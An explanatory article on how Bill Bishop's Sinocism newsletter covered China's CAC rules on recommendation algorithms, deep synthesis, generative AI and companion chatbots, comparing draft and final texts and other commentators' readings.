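# Sinocism's reporting on China's AI regulations

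## What Sinocism is and how it reports on Chinese rules

Sinocism is an English-language email newsletter about Chinese politics, business and policy. Bill Bishop, an American entrepreneur and former media executive, writes it from Washington, DC, and sends it to subscribers four times a week. He reports on how the Chinese Communist Party governs the internet, including the artificial intelligence (AI) rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Three sets of these rules took effect between March 2022 and August 2023. They apply to algorithms that recommend content to users, "deep synthesis" (the regulator's term for text, images, audio and video that AI generates or alters), and generative AI services open to the public.

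### From blocked blog to paid newsletter

Bishop started Sinocism as a side project while living in Beijing. He already wrote Digicha, a blog on digital media in China, and said in Sinocism's first post that he wanted somewhere to discuss broader issues. He admitted that the name is not a real word. It stood for his affection for China and his doubts about much of the hype around it. Accounts disagree about the year Sinocism began. CKGSB, a business school in Beijing, gives 2010; the publishing platform Substack gives 2011; and the technology writer Ben Thompson gives 2012. In The Rebooting Show's *Sinocism's Bill Bishop on building a solo publishing business*, a podcast interview with Brian Morrissey, Bishop was unsure whether he had renamed and launched the blog in late 2011 or January 2012. The later dates probably refer to that relaunch.

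He had studied Chinese at Middlebury College, spent part of 1989 at Peking University and earned a master's degree at Johns Hopkins, where he focused on Chinese elite politics and the economy. In 1997 he co-founded the financial news site MarketWatch, working on the business side. He lived in Beijing from 2005 to 2015 and ran a video-game company there that failed.

The blog became a newsletter after China blocked it. In the spring of 2012, Bishop was writing about the fall of Bo Xilai, a senior politician whose wife had killed a British man. A friend with millions of followers on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, linked to one of his posts. Bishop told Morrissey that for about twelve hours he had more traffic than ever before. Then the "Great Firewall", which filters foreign websites, blocked the blog for good, and Bishop switched on an option that sent each post out by email.

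Bishop began charging for Sinocism in October 2017, as the first writer on Substack, which handles payments and delivery for independent authors. A subscription was $11 a month at launch and is now $20. *The original Substacker* (Turvill, 2021), a profile in the British trade publication Press Gazette, reports that he brought 30,000 free subscribers with him and took in more than $100,000 on the first day. Within days he asked to invest in Substack, as the company acknowledges, so its favorable accounts of him are better evidence for dates than for the quality of his work.

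By July 2021 Bishop had more than 90,000 subscribers, and he told Turvill that a "single-digit percentage" of them paid. In *Get smarter about China*, Bishop says his newsletters now have nearly 400,000 readers, but he does not say how many pay. *Bill Bishop*, a short biography from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts paid subscribers only in the "thousands". Bishop lists diplomats, policymakers, investors, executives, journalists and academics among his readers. He also proudly reprints a July 2021 notice from a magazine of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that describes the newsletter as a must-read for Western elites who watch China.

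### What an issue contains

*Hong Kong fire; Politburo study session on strengthening Internet governance; Japan-China* (Bishop, 2025), the issue of 1 December 2025, is a good example of Sinocism's format. Its full title lists five stories. A quotation from an official text appears below the title. In this issue, the text is the readout (the official published summary) of a Politburo study session, a meeting at which the Party's top leaders hear an expert on one topic and Xi Jinping sets out policy on it. The "Summary of the Essential Eight", a numbered digest of the day's main stories, comes next.

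The items vary in length and format. The first, on a deadly fire in Hong Kong, is a few sentences of plain news. In the second, Bishop gives the agenda of a Politburo meeting and notes that two senior leaders were missing from the television report of the study session held later that day. The third, on the study session and the place of AI in governing the internet, is the longest. It has his reading of the meeting, then a passage of the readout in English, then two extracts from an article in the Party newspaper *Study Times*, each in English with the Chinese text underneath. The free text ends after the fifth item with a notice that the post is for paid subscribers.

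Such an issue gives its reader selection, translation and interpretation, and each supports a different kind of claim about Bishop's views.

Bishop selects what he thinks deserves attention. The *Study Times* article came from a deputy head of Beijing's municipal propaganda department, and few people outside China would have come across it. Bishop included it because he thought it worth reading, not necessarily because he agreed with it. He has called himself an "analyst, commentator and meta-editor" and insists that he is not a journalist. He told Morrissey that he chose the format because China is too big and complicated for him to write a useful essay three times a week. Law firms more often publish article-by-article commentary on new regulations.

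Bishop did little translation in the early years because he assumed that anyone serious about China could read the sources. That assumption became harder to keep once he needed a wider paying audience. Where he prints the Chinese text as well, readers can check the English against it. A translated passage expresses the original writer's views, not Sinocism's. In one of the *Study Times* extracts, for example, a propaganda official calls for training AI models so that Core Socialist Values, the Party's official list of twelve values, run through them.

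Bishop usually hedges his own interpretations. He writes that a phrase in the readout "suggests" a directive, or that a meeting "likely presages" a crackdown. In these cases the official text is close by, so readers can judge the inference. Elsewhere he relies on what he has heard. In the item on advanced chips, he writes that his "understanding" is that Washington agreed to hold off on new export controls, and he names no source. He may well have good sources, since he told Morrissey that well-placed readers write back and tell him things. But readers can't check such a claim against a published text, so they have to rely on his reputation.

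Bishop gives more of his opinions in Sharp China, a weekly podcast he has made with the host Andrew Sharp since 2022. Thompson, whose technology newsletter Stratechery produces it jointly with Sinocism, wrote at its launch that he had always hoped for more of Bishop's views on the news and that the podcast would give Bishop room for them. Bishop and Sharp discussed AI in China, among other topics, in a Stratechery interview looking back on the podcast's first year.

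The paywall limits what anyone can conclude from the free text. On 1 December 2025 it hid three of the eight items and the full translation of the readout, which Bishop said he had included. The free text can show that he covered a rule and what he said about it there, but not that he ignored a rule or had nothing more to say, because he may have commented in the text that only subscribers can read.

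### A regulator with two names

Bishop's habit of reading official texts for political signals suits the CAC, which is both a state regulator and a Party office. The China Media Project, a research group on Chinese media and political language, explains that China has long had single offices with two names. The practice goes back to the Leninist model of parallel Party and state structures, which the Party took from the Soviet Union in the 1920s.

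DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, explains how the CAC became such an office. In 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, created a State Internet Information Office within its own information office, which was itself the state name of a Party propaganda body. In 2014 the new office merged with the staff office of a Party group on cybersecurity chaired by Xi. It kept its Chinese name but took the English name Cyberspace Administration of China. In 2018 the Party made the group a central commission, and the State Council described the CAC in a notice as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. The CAC's website alternates between two banners, one with the hammer and sickle and one with the State Council's emblem.

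Under its Party name, the office serves the commission. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, told Kuo (2023), in *In a League of Its Own*, that it houses the secretariat of the commission, where Xi presides over the heads of all the important Party and state organs. Under its state name, the office writes rules, grants licences and punishes companies. In 2022, for example, it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion. Its leaders hold both Party and state posts. The State Council still makes the state appointments, and Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) lists a new deputy director of the CAC alongside several vice ministers. But DigiChina found that the leaders serving in 2022 had all received their Party posts first. On the CAC's website, the first title listed for Zhuang Rongwen, the director who signed all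 three sets of AI rules, was deputy head of the Party's Central Propaganda Department, and head of the CAC was third.

The CAC publishes neither its budget nor its internal structure, and it is unclear whether the companies it regulates can sue it. In 2019 a court in Harbin held that the CAC's local counterpart was not an administrative organ that could be sued, but DigiChina also found a later case in which the Shanghai counterpart apparently did not contest its status as a defendant. Because so little else is public, outsiders have to rely heavily on published rules and leadership readouts, the kind of material that Bishop selects and translates.

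### From draft to binding rule

Much happens before the public sees a draft rule. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) traces the deep synthesis rule back to face-swap videos that caught the Chinese public's attention. From 2017 to 2020, regulators took stopgap measures against particular applications, while policy analysts and technical bodies close to the government studied what a broader rule might look like.

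After that the steps are fairly regular. The rules on recommendation algorithms, or Algorithm Provisions, went through them as follows:

1. The CAC published a draft for comment on 27 August 2021 and took responses until 26 September, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Thirty days is the usual period, although the CAC sometimes allows less.
2. It revised the text. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, note that the draft put the CAC alone in charge of administering the rules, while the final version gave other authorities a share.
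3. An internal CAC meeting adopted the revised text on 16 November. The market regulator and the ministries in charge of industry and policing gave their agreement, and the heads of all four bodies put their names to the order, which carries the date 31 December. The opening of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2022), the official Chinese text, records these steps.
4. The CAC announced the rules on 4 January 2022, as Xinhua's *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* (2022) reported the same day, and they took effect on 1 March.

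The rules on deep synthesis (the Deep Synthesis Provisions) and on generative AI (the Interim Measures) followed the same route. Law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' overview, *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023), gives the dates for the deep synthesis rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) names the seven bodies that issued the generative AI rules.

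| Rules | Draft for comment | Published | In force | Issuing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Provisions | 27 August 2021 | 4 January 2022 | 1 March 2022 | CAC; State Administration for Market Regulation; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Ministry of Public Security |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | 28 January 2022 | 11 December 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Ministry of Public Security |
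| Interim Measures | 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC; National Development and Reform Commission; Ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security; National Radio and Television Administration |

More ministries had to agree on the generative AI rules than on any of the others, yet those rules took the least time, with three months between draft and publication. The deep synthesis rules took more than ten months.

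Issuing rules jointly may also ease a doubt about their legal status. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classes the Algorithm Provisions as a "departmental rule", a type of regulation that binds companies when a state agency issues it. DigiChina doubts that the CAC is formally a state agency and wonders whether its rules might belong to some other category. There is no such doubt about the ministries that sign with it, so their signatures presumably strengthen the order's standing.

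The date of a Sinocism issue matters as much as its subject, because draft rules can change a great deal. *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), describes large revisions to the generative AI rules after public comment, including an exemption for development and internal use that does not reach the public. Anything Bishop wrote about those rules between April and early July 2023 therefore concerned a stricter text than the one now in force.

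## The rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media

The CAC released the draft Algorithm Provisions on Friday, 27 August 2021. On Fridays Bishop ran a discussion thread for subscribers instead of a regular issue, so the closest regular issues came out the Thursday before and the Monday and Tuesday after. By then the authorities were well into a campaign against internet companies and celebrity culture, and Bishop was trying to work out its overall purpose.

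### The crackdown of summer 2021

A recommendation algorithm chooses what to show a user based on what that user and people with similar tastes have liked before. Creemers gave the example of the music service Spotify in an interview with Schoenmakers (2021), in *How China Wants to Tame Tech’s Use of Algorithms*. Spotify tracks what a user has played and suggests other music enjoyed by people who played the same songs.

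Official complaints about these systems were commercial at first. *Algorithms in the Crosshairs as Authorities Issue New Commentary Guidelines* (Cheng, 2021) cites a 14-point document from January 2021 in which the China Consumers Association listed the ways algorithms harm shoppers. By August the complaints had spread to culture, above all to fan clubs that organised online to push their idols up the popularity charts. On the day the draft was published, *China bans celebrity rankings* (Davidson, 2021) reported that the authorities had outlawed lists ranking stars by popularity. That evening, *China’s cyberspace regulator solicits public opinion on algorithm management* (2021), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, linked the draft to the ban. It cited industry analysts who thought the CAC wanted to clean up an entertainment business that manipulated online rankings. Three days later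 came a limit on gaming for under-18s, which The China Project's *Beijing restricts kids to three hours of gaming per week* (2021) described as another in a run of new rules.

Sinocism's contents lists that summer have the same mixture. In the 12 July issue, *Improving ideological and political work; Xi Jinping Thought student reader*, Bishop (2021) put data reviews for companies planning to list overseas fourth among eight items and the regulators' attention to Tencent, the owner of WeChat, last. A month later, in *Outbreak; China-Russia; Taiwan and the "Summit for Democracy"; Cheng Lei; Patriotic entrepreneurs*, Bishop (2021) admitted that he had been trying to write something cogent about the crackdowns and was "not there yet". He found the explanations for each sector reasonable but suspected they missed a larger pattern.

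On 26 August, the day before the draft, Sinocism's sixth item covered Zhao Wei, a famous actress whose name had vanished from the major video platforms without explanation, and the streaming service iQiyi's decision to drop its idol contests. On 31 August, fan culture was the third of six items in Sinocism (2021). Bishop translated part of an interview from the website of the Party's anti-corruption body, in which a government researcher, Jiang Yu, called the arts part of the "superstructure" and warned against letting capital expand there in a disorderly way. Below it Bishop pasted a definition of the Marxist term, which helps explain why the Party would treat fan clubs as a political problem.

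In the introduction to that issue, Bishop compared the new rules to bamboo shoots after a spring rain. He wrote that each could be justified in isolation, but that readers should consider the "much broader political context", which a Party meeting planned for November might clarify in a way investors would not appreciate. He was commenting on the whole wave of regulation, and the issue does not mention the algorithm draft. The omission is only weak evidence that he overlooked the draft, since Monday's issue was the obvious place to cover it. The issues of 30 August 2021, 4–5 January 2022 and 12 December 2022, and any from 28–31 January 2022, were not available, so it is unknown how Bishop reported either rule when it was released.

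### A short-video app under the Algorithm Provisions

The rules cover much more than recommendation in the everyday sense. Article 2, in the translation by Toner and colleagues, lists algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter searches, or dispatch work, so the rules apply to both search engines and food-delivery services.

On the day the draft came out, *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (Toner, 2021) used Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, as a test case. The app plays one video after another and tries to keep the user watching. An analyst told Fortune (2021) that the "entire business" of Douyin's owner, ByteDance, rested on recommendation, though he did not expect the rules to destroy the company. Shares in ByteDance's rival Kuaishou had already tumbled after Kuaishou's chief executive warned that regulation would hurt revenue, according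 to a report included in the 26 August issue of Sinocism.

Douyin has to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting material that supports the official line. Article 11 requires the company to show such material on its front page, in its hot searches and topic lists, and in pop-up windows, and to have a way for staff to intervene manually. It may not record unlawful or harmful keywords as a user's interests and recommend videos on that basis. If it finds unlawful content, it must stop the spread, delete the material, keep records and report to the authorities.

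Creemers, writing with Toner, thought the recommendation algorithm rules were the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to govern the order in which people see content online. Censorship and propaganda change what material is available, but on a service with endless videos, controlling the ranking also gives control over much of what people watch.

Douyin needs a permit to provide news. Article 13 bars it from generating fake news and from carrying news from organisations the state has not approved, even if the reports are accurate. Article 14, which forbids fake accounts, fake likes and manipulated rankings, overlaps most directly with the fan-culture campaign.

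Douyin must tell users in general terms how its algorithm works. It must also offer them either an option that isn't based on their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, and let them choose or delete the tags it uses to profile them. Toner doubted that the tags would give users much control, because they are only a small part of how Douyin picks a video. How long someone watched the last video matters at least as much, and the company could hardly display all such data in a form that anyone would read. Turning personalisation off would work, but she found it hard to imagine many people doing so when the recommendations are the reason to open the app.

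She also asked how an app built to hold attention could comply with Article 8, which forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The final text gives no measure of addiction, so the regulator has wide discretion. The duty is stricter for minors. Douyin may not recommend videos to them that could prompt them to copy dangerous behaviour.

Article 21 forbids apps that sell goods from charging customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who also contributed to DigiChina's collection, described how platforms did this. They estimated how much each person would tolerate paying and charged more to repeat buyers, owners of expensive phones and people whose past purchases suggested a large budget.

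Article 20 of the draft requires companies that hand out work by algorithm, such as food-delivery platforms, to protect workers' rights to pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, hours and rewards. It sets no minimum rate or maximum shift. In the 31 August issue, Bishop commented on a related case, although he was not discussing the draft. He noted online claims that state security officers had detained Fang Ran, a doctoral student who studied labour organising, and suggested that Fang's work to help delivery drivers might be the reason. He called it a "nasty irony" that the authorities were cracking down on companies that exploit workers while arresting the people who help them, and concluded that only change directed by the Party was allowed. Article 20 fits that reading because it puts duties on the platform but gives drivers no part in designing the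 algorithm.

Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people have to register, and a mass video app qualifies. Within ten working days of launch, the provider submits its name, the type of algorithm, where it is used, a self-assessment and the text it intends to publish. If the materials are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider then displays on its site or app. On paper this is closer to a notification than a licence, since the service may start before filing and the stated test is whether the file is complete. But the same providers must also carry out a security assessment, and the authorities can inspect them and order corrections. The CAC's first public list of filings, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms, including Douyin's. The CAC later used the same system for chatbots.

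The Provisions themselves allow fines for breaking the duties on addiction, the off switch or filing. For the duties on mainstream values, minors, delivery workers and pricing, Article 32 instead refers the authorities to other laws and rules, so the protection Article 20 gives workers depends on the strength of labour law.

### From the August draft to the January text

Graham Webster of DigiChina listed the main revisions at the top of the final translation. Comparing that text with the experts' comments on the draft shows two more revisions, on user tags and fines.

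| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final text, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| News | No separate article | Permit required; fake news banned |
| Discriminatory or biased user tags | Banned | Ban removed |
| Users' control over their tags | See, edit and delete | Choose or delete |
| Older users | No separate article | Services must meet their needs and guard against fraud |
| Competition | No separate article | No unreasonable restrictions on rival services |
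| Maximum fine | 30,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |

The provision on news strengthened control of information, while individuals lost some protection against profiling. Creemers had called the draft fine, about $4,600, minimal for companies with billions in turnover, and expected it to rise after a change in the law on administrative penalties. It rose to 100,000 yuan, which is still trivial for ByteDance. The power to suspend "information updates" in serious cases is probably a bigger threat to an app that depends on new videos.

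Readers characterised the rules differently depending on which articles they emphasised. In The China Project's *Editor’s note for Friday, August 27, 2021* (2021), the editor Jeremy Goldkorn acknowledged that political control was a clear concern, but he found many of the provisions sensible and thought they would suit the United States. He quoted the analyst Kendra Schaefer, who believed that China had gone beyond the European Union in regulating data. DigiChina's contributors were more guarded. Toner doubted that parts of the draft would work, and Creemers pointed out that it left government use of algorithms alone and avoided giving citizens strong rights against the state. The number of articles on consumers and workers supports Goldkorn's reading. Creemers's point seems more important for judging what kind of law this is, because the body that protects users from Douyin also decides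 what Douyin must promote.

Goldkorn had paired the draft with a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing planned to stop companies with sensitive consumer data from listing in the United States. The two issues came up together again when the CAC published the final algorithm rules on the same day as new measures on cybersecurity review. Caixin's *CX Daily* (2022) described the measures as a tighter check on data-rich companies seeking foreign listings. The China Project's *Beijing’s cyber watchdog issues new data and algorithm rules* (2022) covered both sets of rules and again judged that most of the algorithm rules protected users and employees. The German think tank MERICS included the algorithm rules in the title of its newsletter, *China's dynamic zero strategy + Kazakhstan + Algorithm rules*, after Covid and the unrest in Kazakhstan.

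### Synthetic text, faces and voices

Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions requires a platform such as Douyin to label any unmarked algorithm-generated video it finds before the video can spread further. The later Deep Synthesis Provisions moved the labeling duty to the companies whose tools make such material.

The CAC published that draft on another Friday, just before the Lunar New Year holiday of 2022. The day before, in *Xi in Shanxi; Blinken-Wang chat; Holiday war films; Anti-monopoly*, Bishop (2022) told subscribers to expect only one or two issues the following week. His fourth item covered signs that anti-monopoly work would intensify, so he was still following the campaign against the platforms five months after the algorithm draft.

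Face-swapping prompted the rules, but Article 23 defines their scope much more broadly. It covers articles, chatbot replies, cloned voices, music, generated or retouched images, altered gestures and virtual scenes. Because it includes text, the rules applied to chatbots as soon as they took effect, seven months before China had rules written for generative AI.

Suppose someone uses an app to put a colleague's face on an actor and posts the result on Douyin. The app's provider must verify the user's real identity, for instance through a phone number or identity card, before letting the user publish anything. Because the app edits a face, the provider must also prompt the user to inform the colleague and obtain separate consent. The same applies to apps that edit voices. This safeguard is weak because the provider does not have to check that the colleague agreed.

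The finished video must carry a technical mark that does not interfere with use and lets the provider trace the file. It also needs a conspicuous label, which Article 17 requires for anything that might confuse or mislead the public, including face swaps, imitated voices and text that simulates a human writer. Nobody may remove or hide the labels.

If a synthetic video spreads a false story, the provider must refute it, keep records and report to the CAC. The rules do not define false information, and a company that wants to stay out of trouble will probably follow the official account of events. Providers whose services can sway public opinion, and the companies that supply them with the technology, must also file their algorithms under the 2022 system.

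### The labelling rules of 2025

The 2022 text did not specify what a label should look like or what a platform should do with an unlabelled file. The CAC and three other bodies addressed both questions in the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, issued in March 2025 and effective from 1 September. A mandatory national standard with the technical details took effect the same day.

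The measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit ones in a file's metadata. A generated video needs a visible notice on its opening frame and near the player, and its metadata must identify it as synthetic and give the provider's name or code. Douyin then has to check what people upload:

- If the metadata marks the video as synthetic, Douyin tells viewers that it is.
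- If the metadata has no such mark but the uploader declares the video synthetic, Douyin tells viewers that it may be.
- If there is neither, but Douyin detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it can treat the video as suspected synthetic content and warn viewers.

Metadata is easy to strip, so catching a determined deceiver depends largely on how well the third check, Douyin's detection, works. Users can also ask a provider for a file without the visible label. The provider may agree if its user agreement sets out the user's responsibility for labelling, and it must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

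## The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC released its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and Bishop's first reaction is still available in full. Sinocism's *Xi inspects Guangdong; Lula to China; Draft AI rules; Macron; Sandstorms*, written the same day, covers the draft in the fourth of its eight items, after Xi's tour of Guangdong, the latest economic data and the fallout from the French president's remarks on his way home from China.

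### Bishop's verdict on the draft

Bishop wrote that the CAC, as expected, wanted Chinese AI to have "high political consciousness", and he quoted the clause on Core Socialist Values. But he wrote that the proposal "does not seem unreasonable", given how China already regulates the internet and how much uncertainty the breakthroughs in AI had created. He called it "likely quite supportive" of the country's AI industry.

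He compared the draft with other Chinese internet rules and found it ordinary. Creemers made the same point in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of specialists' reactions. He found the banned content, the liability of large providers and the security requirements familiar from earlier CAC rules.

Bishop left open how AI "imbued with socialist core values" would operate outside China. The final rules cover only services to the mainland public, so they do not apply to a chatbot offered only abroad. But a company that used the same model for its domestic and foreign chatbots would still export any political limits it had trained into the model.

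Bishop collected differing reactions under the item. The Financial Times expected the draft to slow the rollout of a chatbot that Alibaba had unveiled hours earlier. A Chinese commentary, which he printed in both languages, described the CAC as encouraging and cited the draft's promise of state support for independent innovation. He also included a joke from Weibo: "We'll have to add the 'Party spirit' to our AI." His own verdict is closer to that of the Chinese commentary. He did not explain how a security review before launch would help the industry, though he may have thought that companies preferred a known procedure to none.

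Bishop translated all five points of Article 4, on values, discrimination, competition, accuracy and the rights of others, but not the draft's later articles on liability and the quality of training data. For an overview, he referred readers to a short summary by Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected.

### What the draft demanded

*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) provides the full English text. Article 4 requires generated content to reflect Core Socialist Values, which goes further than banning a list of topics. It also requires the content to be "true and accurate". Kimball Chen, writing for DigiChina, objected that language models learn patterns in text and cannot tell true statements from false ones.

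Triolo saw a different difficulty for the censors, who were used to blocking websites and forbidden words. Keyword filters do not work on a system that composes a new answer to every question. He expected the CAC to push companies to build political limits into the models through the choice of training data and human feedback on answers, but he doubted that the regulator had the technical capacity to check the results.

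Article 5 holds a provider responsible, as the producer, for whatever its product generates. The rule also covers companies that let other businesses use their models through a programming interface. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, found the rule appealingly simple but impractical, because it would make developers responsible for how their customers designed their own apps.

Article 7 makes the provider responsible for the legality of its training data. The data may not contain material that infringes intellectual property, and the provider must be able to "ensure" that the data is accurate, objective and diverse. Developers collect training data by copying huge numbers of web pages, often with unclear copyright status. Toner thought the clause might lead Chinese teams to build better filters, but would more likely leave them short of data.

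Article 6 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing before any generative AI product reaches the public.

### How the final text differs

Comments on the draft closed on 10 May. An internal meeting of the Cyberspace Administration of China adopted the measures on 23 May, and they were published on 13 July. Getting the six other issuing bodies to agree presumably took up much of the time between adoption and publication. The table compares the draft with the English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

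| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products; services to the public | Services to the mainland public only |
| Guiding principle | State support for basic AI technology | Equal emphasis on development and security |
| Political values | Output must reflect Core Socialist Values | Providers and users must uphold them |
| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Effective measures to increase accuracy |
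| Quality of training data | Provider must ensure it | Effective measures to increase it |
| Security assessment | Every public product, before launch | Services that can sway opinion or mobilise people; no time stated |
| Users' real identity | Required | Clause removed |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |
| Unacceptable output | Filter it; retrain the model within three months | Stop and remove it promptly; correct the model; report to the authorities |
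| Fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | No separate fine |
| Services from abroad | No separate article | CAC can have them blocked |
| Issued by | CAC | CAC and six other bodies |

The change from "ensure" to "effective measures" probably matters most to developers, because a company can document that it filtered billions of sentences but can't guarantee that they are accurate. Article 7 of the final text still requires providers to use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) reports that the final text no longer holds providers responsible for the legality of their data sources, but deleting the sentence that did so left these requirements in place.

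The exemption for research may be partly a clarification. Toner had noticed that the draft's scope included research and development, while its later articles dealt only with providers. In Chinese, the sentence defining the scope can also be read more narrowly, as covering only those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. The final text removes this ambiguity by exempting companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

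Article 3 gives equal weight to development and security and provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision that varies with the type of service. Article 6 adds support for chips, shared computing power and public collections of training data. These are matters of economic and science policy more than internet censorship, so the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the science ministry probably contributed to these articles.

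Political control did not loosen in the same way. The final text drops the draft's vague ban on content that might upset economic or social order, but it adds a ban on content that harms "the nation's image" or undermines social stability. The duty to uphold the values now applies to using a chatbot as well as providing one. The final text also drops the ban on profiling users, just as the final Algorithm Provisions dropped a ban on discriminatory tags. It does, however, forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal information.

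### Launching a chatbot under each text

If a company trains a language model and at first lets only its own engineers use it, the final rules do not yet apply. Under the draft, the company's lawyers would have had to decide whether the rules already applied.

The company then sells the model to a bank, whose staff use it to write internal reports. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers at Covington & Burling, told DigiChina they could not tell whether "the public" in the draft included business customers. The final exemption appears to cover this sale. If the bank puts the chatbot on its website for customers, the exemption ends. The definition of a provider still includes firms that supply a model through a programming interface, so the company may be responsible along with the bank, and the objection Toner raised in April still applies.

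The draft would have required the company to complete the security assessment and algorithm filing before opening the chatbot to the public. The final text requires both only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, but a general-purpose chatbot with millions of users would almost certainly qualify. The narrower wording helps a specialised tool, such as one that drafts product descriptions, more than it helps a rival to ChatGPT.

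The draft would have required companies to collect users' real identities at sign-up, but the final text mentions only a service agreement. The change does not necessarily give users anonymity, because the deleted clause merely invoked the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions already required identity checks for people who publish through such services.

If a user coaxed a company's chatbot into an answer that incites separatism, the draft rules would have required the company to filter such answers and retrain the model within three months. The final text sets no fixed period for retraining, but the company must act promptly and report the answer to the authorities. If the user was deliberately breaking the law, the company must also restrict or suspend the account where appropriate, keep records and report the violation.

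Inspectors may then ask where the training data came from. The draft would have required the company to supply information that could affect users' trust, including the source, scale and quality of its data, but did not make clear whether users would see it. Under the final text, the company must explain its data to the inspectors, who must keep commercial secrets. The final text sets no fine of its own, but officials can penalize the company under other laws or, in serious cases, suspend the service. As under the Algorithm Provisions, suspension is a bigger threat than a fine. The draft had capped fines at about $14,000.

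### Sinocism and its rivals in July

The day before the final text came out, Bishop wrote in the first item of Sinocism's *Official love for platform companies; Chen Yixin on the counter-espionage law* that the crackdown on technology companies was over. He explained that a struggling economy and worries about jobs had led the authorities to begin a "charm offensive", including a meeting that day between Premier Li Qiang and several of the companies. He expected the regulation to stay and prevent a return to earlier growth and profit margins, but he thought the political risk had receded for the foreseeable future.

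Bishop made this judgement about platform companies before the Interim Measures appeared. The issue of 13 July 2023 was not available, so it is unknown whether he read the changes as a loosening. That reading would have fitted his July view of the companies and his mild verdict in April, but he may never have made that argument.

Another newsletter, Pekingnology, compared the final text with the draft the same day. *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) called the final text much more supportive than expected and connected it with Li's meeting. Jia and Wang also saw openings for companies whose products do not face the public, and they pointed out the new power to block foreign services. Working quickly led them to make two mistakes. They wrote that the draft had mentioned discrimination only by race, nationality and gender,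 and so found a heavier burden in the final list, but Article 4 of the draft already listed eight grounds and the final text added only health. They also thought that users could now apparently stay anonymous, overlooking the identity rules elsewhere. Their main conclusion holds up better, since most of the duties that companies would have struggled to meet did become lighter.

In April, Zhang (2023) asked in *China's New AI Regulations* whether anyone could enforce the draft. Writing for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, she compared the draft's duties with existing products. She wrote that checking every fact in a training set would be a "herculean task" and that Baidu's chatbot Ernie already made things up. Baidu had described its training data only in broad terms, such as "trillions" of web pages, which she thought would not satisfy the CAC. She expected rival companies and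 the media to report offending answers even if ordinary users kept quiet to protect a favourite chatbot.

Zhang thought the three months allowed for retraining showed that the authorities knew how hard the models were to control and wanted to avoid closing too many of them. She still predicted that censorship would conflict with China's AI ambitions and might leave the country slightly behind the West. Bishop expected the same draft to help the industry. The July revision removed several of the demands that Zhang had called unrealistic, which suggests that her practical objections were sound and that the regulators were more willing to compromise than she had expected.

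Within a day, Bishop gave his subscribers the political clause in both languages, alongside market news and a judgement of how the draft fitted Chinese practice. ChinaTalk gave a much better sense of what an engineer or compliance officer would face. Pekingnology compared the draft with the final rules on the day the final rules appeared, and linked to a complete comparison in Chinese. A week later, The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) reached a similar view of the final rules.

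### Human-like AI and the missing AI law

The CAC has kept writing rules for particular uses of AI. On 27 December 2025 it published draft rules for chatbots that offer emotional companionship. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft excluded products for overseas users and companies' internal tools, much as the Interim Measures do.

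The final version followed on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) lists five issuing bodies: the CAC, the economic planning commission, the industry and public security ministries, and the market regulator. Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026) reports that the rules apply to services offered to the public that imitate human personality, thinking and communication in sustained emotional interaction. Such services may not give minors content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

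A company with a general chatbot may therefore take on additional duties when it adds a virtual friend. The official aims have hardly changed since 2023. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists them as healthy development, regulated use, national security, the public interest and lawful rights, in almost the same words as Article 1 of the Interim Measures.

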